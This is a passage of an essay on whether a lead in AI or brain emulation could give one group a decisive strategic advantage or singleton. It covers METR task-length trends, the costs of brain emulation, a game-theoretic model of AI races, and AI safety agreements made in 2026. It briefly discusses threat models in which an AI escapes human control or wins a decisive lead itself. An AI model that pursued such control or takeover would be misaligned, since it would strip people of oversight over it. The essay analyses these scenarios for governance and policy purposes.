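Bostrom thinks a lead of a few months might be enough for the first superintelligent machine to stop its competitors and form a singleton. Whether that is enough depends on how long the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that this step might take days rather than years. A project a few months ahead would then finish it before its rivals had begun. If it took twenty years, several projects could be going through it at the same time.

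A small group would have to become far more productive to gain a decisive lead. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about this chapter of the book, quoted an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, replied that even then the team would have a modest fraction of world output. A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year or about three months at one a week.

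The commenter thought a group could dominate with much less, for example by overcoming the world's main armies or by stealing what others produce. Christiano doubted this because he thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He thought an extremely rich firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to confiscate everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capabilities could lead to a decisive advantage. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent if the one thing it owned became far more valuable than everything else.

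The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949 and did not take over the world. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The case shows that a monopoly on a terrible weapon is not always decisive, especially when the owner has few of them and is reluctant to use them.

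In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". This comparison is less alarming than he intends, given what happened after 1945. His stronger claim, which Amadori and colleagues quote, is that the leader could destroy even a nuclear-armed rival's forces without serious casualties. That would be decisive, but the leader would have to find or intercept almost every missile, and nobody has shown that superintelligence would make this possible.

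The leading group might gain a decisive lead without fighting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Global research effort now grows by under 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing over 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once AI did about as much mental work as humans, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. If progress were ten times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, longer than the American lead in atomic bombs.

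MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to expand explosively as well. If most of the expansion happened in one country or coalition, it could become a de facto world government without conquering anyone. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent a year. Its share would be about 90 per cent after five years and 99.6 per cent after ten. Other countries would keep their own governments, but they would depend on the leader for nearly everything they bought, and it could spend more on its military than all of them combined. Countries with nuclear weapons might still be able to refuse its orders, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton until it could defend itself against those weapons.

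### What leads in AI look like

So far, leads in AI have been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors took about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which did about as well on many of the same tests.

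Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. It is a little early to judge this prediction, but in October 2026 the leading companies were still overtaking one another.

Meanwhile, AI systems have come to improve more in the same number of months. Amadori and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of task a system can complete by itself, measured by the time the task takes a person. They say this length doubles every seven months, but also that it rose from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025, which implies a doubling time of under five months. METR's update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and later estimates are nearer four. With a four-month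 lead, a group's systems could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's if the doubling time is seven months, and twice as long if it is four. Being able to do tasks twice as long does not make a system twice as powerful, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a lead matters.

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, which probably speeds up research somewhat. But people still set the priorities, and the companies draw on the same published research, the same pool of engineers and the same few chip makers. KatjaGrace notes that until a project's own systems produce most of its improvement, the improvement comes mainly from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. The short leads of recent years are to be expected at this stage. They are good evidence that a company cannot easily stay ahead while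 it depends on the same sources as its competitors, but weak evidence about a company whose own systems do nearly all its research in secret.

Slow progress would not rule out a decisive lead either, as *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues by analogy with historical cases. A group could gain such a lead by using everyone else's published work while hiding its own. If the group made a tenth of all discoveries and progress was steady, its competitors would be about a year behind after a decade. If it made half of them, they would be five years behind. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that nobody steals or repeats the hidden work. They suggest that secrecy alone would rarely give a small group a decisive lead, but might give one to a country with half the world's researchers.

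### Why uploads might be different

A company that wants to catch up in AI needs chips, data and engineers, and many companies have all three. To make an upload, it would also need a machine that could scan a whole brain in enough detail, and good models of brain cells. If only one group had a working scanner, its competitors could be stuck for years, however many computers they owned. The group would need to scan each person only once, so if a scan cost $10 billion and the group made ten million copies, the scanning cost would be $1,000 per copy.

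Competitors would also learn less from an upload's work than from an AI model's. AI companies can train their models on the answers of a rival's model, but nobody could reconstruct a lawyer's brain from her contracts. This would help the leader rent out its uploads' work without giving away the technology. Shulman made a similar point in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, where uploads sell their services over the internet while their files stay in a safe place.

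The same files would make the lead fragile, because a thief who stole one good upload and the software to run it could skip all the scanning and most of the research. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson expects many leaks, while Shulman notes that firms and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany better than from the Soviet Union, which Shulman attributes to the communist sympathies of some of its scientists. A project staffed by loyal copies might keep its secrets better. A stolen upload might refuse to work for the thief, but the thief could reset it and lie to it again, as could be done with Shulman's police.

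The leader's rate of expansion would depend on the price of hardware when uploading first worked. If an upload needed computers costing $1 million a year, a $1 billion budget would pay for 1,000 of them, about the staff of a large laboratory. At $100 a year, the same budget would pay for ten million. Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* describes the safer case, in which scanning and cell models are good enough well before computers are cheap. Uploads would then replace human workers gradually as the price of computing fell, and other groups would have time to produce their own.

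Nobody knows which case is more likely, because estimates of the computing power an upload would need differ so widely. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites figures from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, and gives 2019 and 2111 as the years supercomputers would reach them. If the low figure is right, there may already be plenty of computing power for uploads when someone learns to scan a brain, and the first group to do so could have millions of workers almost at once. If the requirement is much higher, the first uploads would be slow and rare, and a lead of a few months would give little advantage.

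In the dangerous case, the group that made the first upload would still need somebody's computers to run it on. If a few companies owned most of them, they could demand a share of the profits or rent the computers to several upload projects at once. A government that controlled enough computers could seize the upload and take the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no one country could easily monopolise advanced AI. The same policy would force the first upload project to bargain with several governments before it could expand far. Shulman said in the 2008 debate that he would rather rely on treaties backed by inspection than on the leading developer's good motives. Such a treaty would be much easier to negotiate while nobody had enough hardware to win alone.

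## Which comes first: uploads, artificial intelligence or institutions

A treaty on uploading would have to be in force before uploads became cheap to copy, so its chances depend on how long brain emulation will take and what else will change first. Hanson assumed in 1994 that uploads would arrive before anyone could program human-level AI. People who want a singleton to come first assume that political change can happen faster than progress in neuroscience. Research from 2025 and 2026 makes a third order, AI first and uploading later, look much more likely than either.

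### How far brain emulation has come

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for emulating a whole brain (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes large advances since then in mapping brains, recording their activity and simulating them.

They define emulation strictly. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. They call this a simulation, because it gives plausible outputs without the causes that produced the originals. An emulation has to work through the same internal steps as the brain, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Progress so far depends heavily on the size of the animal:

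| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What simulations can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | The whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Control of eye movements, responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | About 170,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Parts of feeding and grooming, finding odours |
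| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tests of computer capacity with simplified neurons |

A recent experiment on the fruit fly shows how much behaviour wiring alone can explain. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the wiring diagram of one female fly into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. Without training the network, they put it in a simulated body, with one fixed rule to convert odours and approaching objects into sensory signals and another to convert the activity of leg neurons into steps. On average, the simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections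 but kept the number each neuron had, it reached only 18 per cent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent.

The simulation matched real flies much less closely than the 95 per cent figure suggests. The team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met the standards it had set beforehand. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate its target until the team added an electrical connection by hand, because the wiring diagram records only chemical ones. In the simulation, an odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. Stronger drive to the legs on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

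Other models get good behaviour from training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses a fly's wiring as the architecture of a controller that learns to move a simulated body. This could be useful in robotics but is weaker evidence about emulation, because training can compensate for anything missing from the wiring diagram.

A human upload would need much more than a larger map of the brain. Nobody has recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, so researchers have little to check a whole-brain model against. Most models also keep the strength of their connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post written with the help of an AI model, points out that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. It could not replace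 a lawyer, for example, because it would forget the beginning of every meeting. To fix this, scientists would have to find the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue, so they can examine each piece only once.

Cost is the other obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing would add $7 billion to $21 billion. AI is making the tracing much cheaper. Recent zebrafish projects have spent roughly $100 per neuron; at that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. It also projects that emulations of insects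 and small fish could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "likely a few decades away".

AI is advancing much faster. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete has recently doubled every three or four months. Neuroscientists' capacity to collect data has doubled about every 4.3 years, though the two measures are not directly comparable. AI also has far more resources. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and according to the forum post, the field receives low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. The post's author expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. That forecast could easily be wrong, but at the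 present rate, uploads would come first only if it were wrong by decades.

### If uploads come first

Hanson expected this order because he thought designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people had ever attempted. Language models have made his assumption much less plausible. Uploads could still come first if AI progress stalled or governments banned advanced AI but let neuroscience continue. A successful ban on superintelligence would therefore make the older arguments about uploads more relevant.

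Those arguments hold almost unchanged in this order, because human-like work would still be worth paying for. Hanson's falling wages, Bostrom's selection among copies and Shulman's superorganisms would all apply. But the speed of these changes looks doubtful. The forum post estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. If it takes 20,000 chips and each rents for $2 an hour, one upload would cost about $350 million a year. To compete with a lawyer paid $100,000 a year, the cost would have to fall about 3,500-fold, or nearly 12 halvings. If the cost halved every two years, that would take about 24 years. Even if the chip estimate is a hundred times too high, it would take about ten years.

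Years would probably pass, then, between the first upload and mass copying. The first uploads could speed up the research that made later ones cheaper, as Shulman expects, but a few dozen would add little to the work of existing scientists. States would therefore still have time after the first scan to set up an authority or a strong treaty.

At first, very few people could decide to scan someone, because only a government or a very rich company could organise it. The post estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers. The scan would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers might be people who were already dying. A national regulator could easily find such a project, but it would have more trouble later, when anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers could run the upload.

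### If AI comes first

Hanson wrote in 1994 that having loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work. Uploads that arrived after such machines would enter an economy that did not need their labour. If an AI could draft contracts on a few chips, no lender would pay for 20,000 chips to run a human lawyer. The argument that competition among uploads would lower wages would matter much less, because AI would already have lowered them.

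People might still want to upload to avoid death or to keep up with faster minds. The number of uploads would then depend on how much money people had and what the law allowed. An upload supported by savings or a basic income would not have to compete for work as long as its property was safe. Property rights would therefore matter even more than in Hanson's scenario, because neither humans nor uploads could go back to earning a living if they lost what they owned.

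Bostrom's argument about selection still holds, because it applies to any minds that people can copy and alter. It may be stronger for AI, because engineers might build AI systems as useful modules without consciousness from the start, whereas they would have to take uploads apart to produce such modules. Tested copies of an AI could also do the work of Shulman's police and treaty monitors, for good or bad governments, without anyone scanning a brain. His advice to choose the first uploads carefully would become advice about which aims to give the first powerful AIs. Caplan's worry about ageless rulers would remain, since a dictator served by machines might still want to upload himself.

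AI could shorten the wait for uploading but would not eliminate it. Technicians would still have to preserve, slice, stain and photograph the tissue, and they would want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain. According to the forum post, uploading would take at least about six months from the point when AI can do nearly all the research, and more than a year is realistic. At the rate of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, any contest for a decisive lead might well be over by then.

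Whoever won that contest, whether a company, a government, or the AI itself if people had lost control of it, would decide about uploading. A singleton might therefore exist before uploading even if nobody had argued for one. If several powers remained, each could set its own rules for uploading at first, because a few expensive uploads would hardly affect the balance between them. Competition between their AIs would be the more urgent problem.

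### If a world authority comes first

If an authority existed before either technology, it could decide who might upload, how many copies each person could make and what taxes they would pay. Bostrom's remedy would work best in this order, because no families of copies would yet be rich enough to resist it. But Caplan also has most reason to fear this order, because the officials who decided on uploading could be the first to benefit from it. A founding treaty might forbid them to upload until years after leaving office, but they would control the police who enforced it.

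There may be enough time to build such an authority before uploading. If human uploads are 30 years away, states could start with inspections and add powers slowly. AI leaves much less time. Six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957, and almost seventy years later the members of the European Union, its successor, still have their own armies and can leave, as Britain did. A world authority needed within five or ten years would have to form far faster, among states that trust each other far less.

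### Whether to concentrate power now or wait

A simple calculation can show what someone has to believe to prefer waiting. The numbers are purely illustrative, and *q* and *r* do not have the meanings they had in the earlier comparison of risks. Let *p* be the chance that a singleton formed now would be permanently bad, and *p′* the chance if it formed later with better institutions. Let *q* be the chance that unrestrained competition would end in permanent loss, and *r* the chance that waiting would forfeit the opportunity to form a singleton at all. If all the losses are equally bad, waiting is better when

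*rq* + (1 − *r*)*p′* < *p*.

With *p* = 0.3, *p′* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, the left side is 0.1 + 0.4*r*, so waiting is better when *r* is below 0.5. In general, when *q* is larger than *p*, the break-even value of *r* is (*p* − *p′*)/(*q* − *p′*).

Caplan mainly argues for a higher *p*, because he thinks people underrate the danger of world government. If *p* is 0.4, waiting is better as long as *r* is below 0.75. Hanson would argue for a lower *q*, since he expects competition under law to leave most people better off. If *q* is only 0.2, waiting is better whatever *r* is, because even losing the opportunity would be less dangerous than forming a singleton now. Bostrom gives no number for *q*, but his argument implies a high one if the traits people value turn out to be a competitive disadvantage. If *q* is 0.9, waiting is better only while *r* is below 0.25.

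Shulman gives reasons both to raise and to lower *p′*. Well-chosen uploads could make a later authority safer, but the tests that keep its police loyal could also make a tyranny permanent. If *p′* is 0.25, so that better institutions hardly help, the break-even *r* is only 0.2. Assadi's work is relevant to both *r* and *q*, because states that coordinate could keep the opportunity open for longer and would restrain their competition in the meantime.

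The dispute over decisive leads is largely about *r*, which grows with time. If the chance of losing the opportunity is 5 per cent a year, *r* reaches 0.5 after about 13½ years. At 15 per cent a year, it takes a little over four. The slow progress of brain emulation suggests that 5 per cent is the more realistic figure for an authority meant only to control uploading. For one meant to control AI, 15 per cent may be more realistic, but four years is probably too short for institutions to improve enough to bring *p* down to *p′*. Slowing the technology would reduce the annual risk and leave more time to improve institutions.

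### Whether states could agree to slow down

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute a claim made by many critics of a pause on superintelligence, that each state would do better to continue whatever the others did. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −*C*. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower but does not take that risk.

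Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two values it considers, 0.1. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 5), the formulas give these average payoffs to the first state:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
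| First state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

A state does clearly better by pausing if its rival pauses, but slightly better by racing if its rival races. Both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so they need some way to reassure each other. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". With the same settings, it occurs when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race ("Preemption"), and above it both pause even without an agreement ("Safe Harmony"). If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which it pauses and the weaker state races to catch up ("Subversion").

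Reducing the stakes helps. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because racing is then less likely to secure a win.

The result does not apply to every kind of moratorium. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the prize by developing AI safely, which is why a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each. An indefinite ban would remove that chance, so its appeal would depend on how much each state valued the status quo. The model also has only two players, who choose once and agree about *C*. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, and they acknowledge that elections can push governments towards short-term choices.

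They argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This evidence is mixed, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a poll in which most Americans want caution does not show that their government would accept inspections.

States might find it harder to agree on *C* for uploading than for superintelligence. A machine that nobody controls threatens its makers along with everyone else, but a country that allowed copying might enjoy years of growth before any harm appeared. But a ban on scanning human brains would be easier to check than a ban on training AI, because inspectors could look for thousands of specialised microscopes and the laboratories that supply them with tissue. The ban would work best before the first good scan, because after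 that someone could smuggle the scan across a border.

### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The agreements of 2026 show how much governments and companies can coordinate when they consider a technology dangerous, though none of them mentions uploading. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators can find and report dangers, but neither promise gives them authority over a rival company that decides to go faster.

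On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

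The signatories met officials again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that January date. Each company will choose its own auditor, and its own board will judge the results. It took nine weeks just to set these dates. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by over 40 per cent in that time.

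The United States and China have agreed to even less. They announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could prepare inspectors for a later treaty, but the incident channel works only if a government chooses to admit an incident.

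Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has given details of what the guardrails would require or how they would apply. Neither government has announced a right to inspect the other's computers or a penalty for breaking a promise, so the agreement could not yet do the main things a treaty on copied minds would have to do.

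The strongest control on hardware is still one the United States imposes alone. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to let China buy only older American chips and would accept selling it none. He also acknowledged that China makes its own. Export controls can slow a rival for a time without its consent, but they give it a reason to build an industry that no foreign government can restrict.
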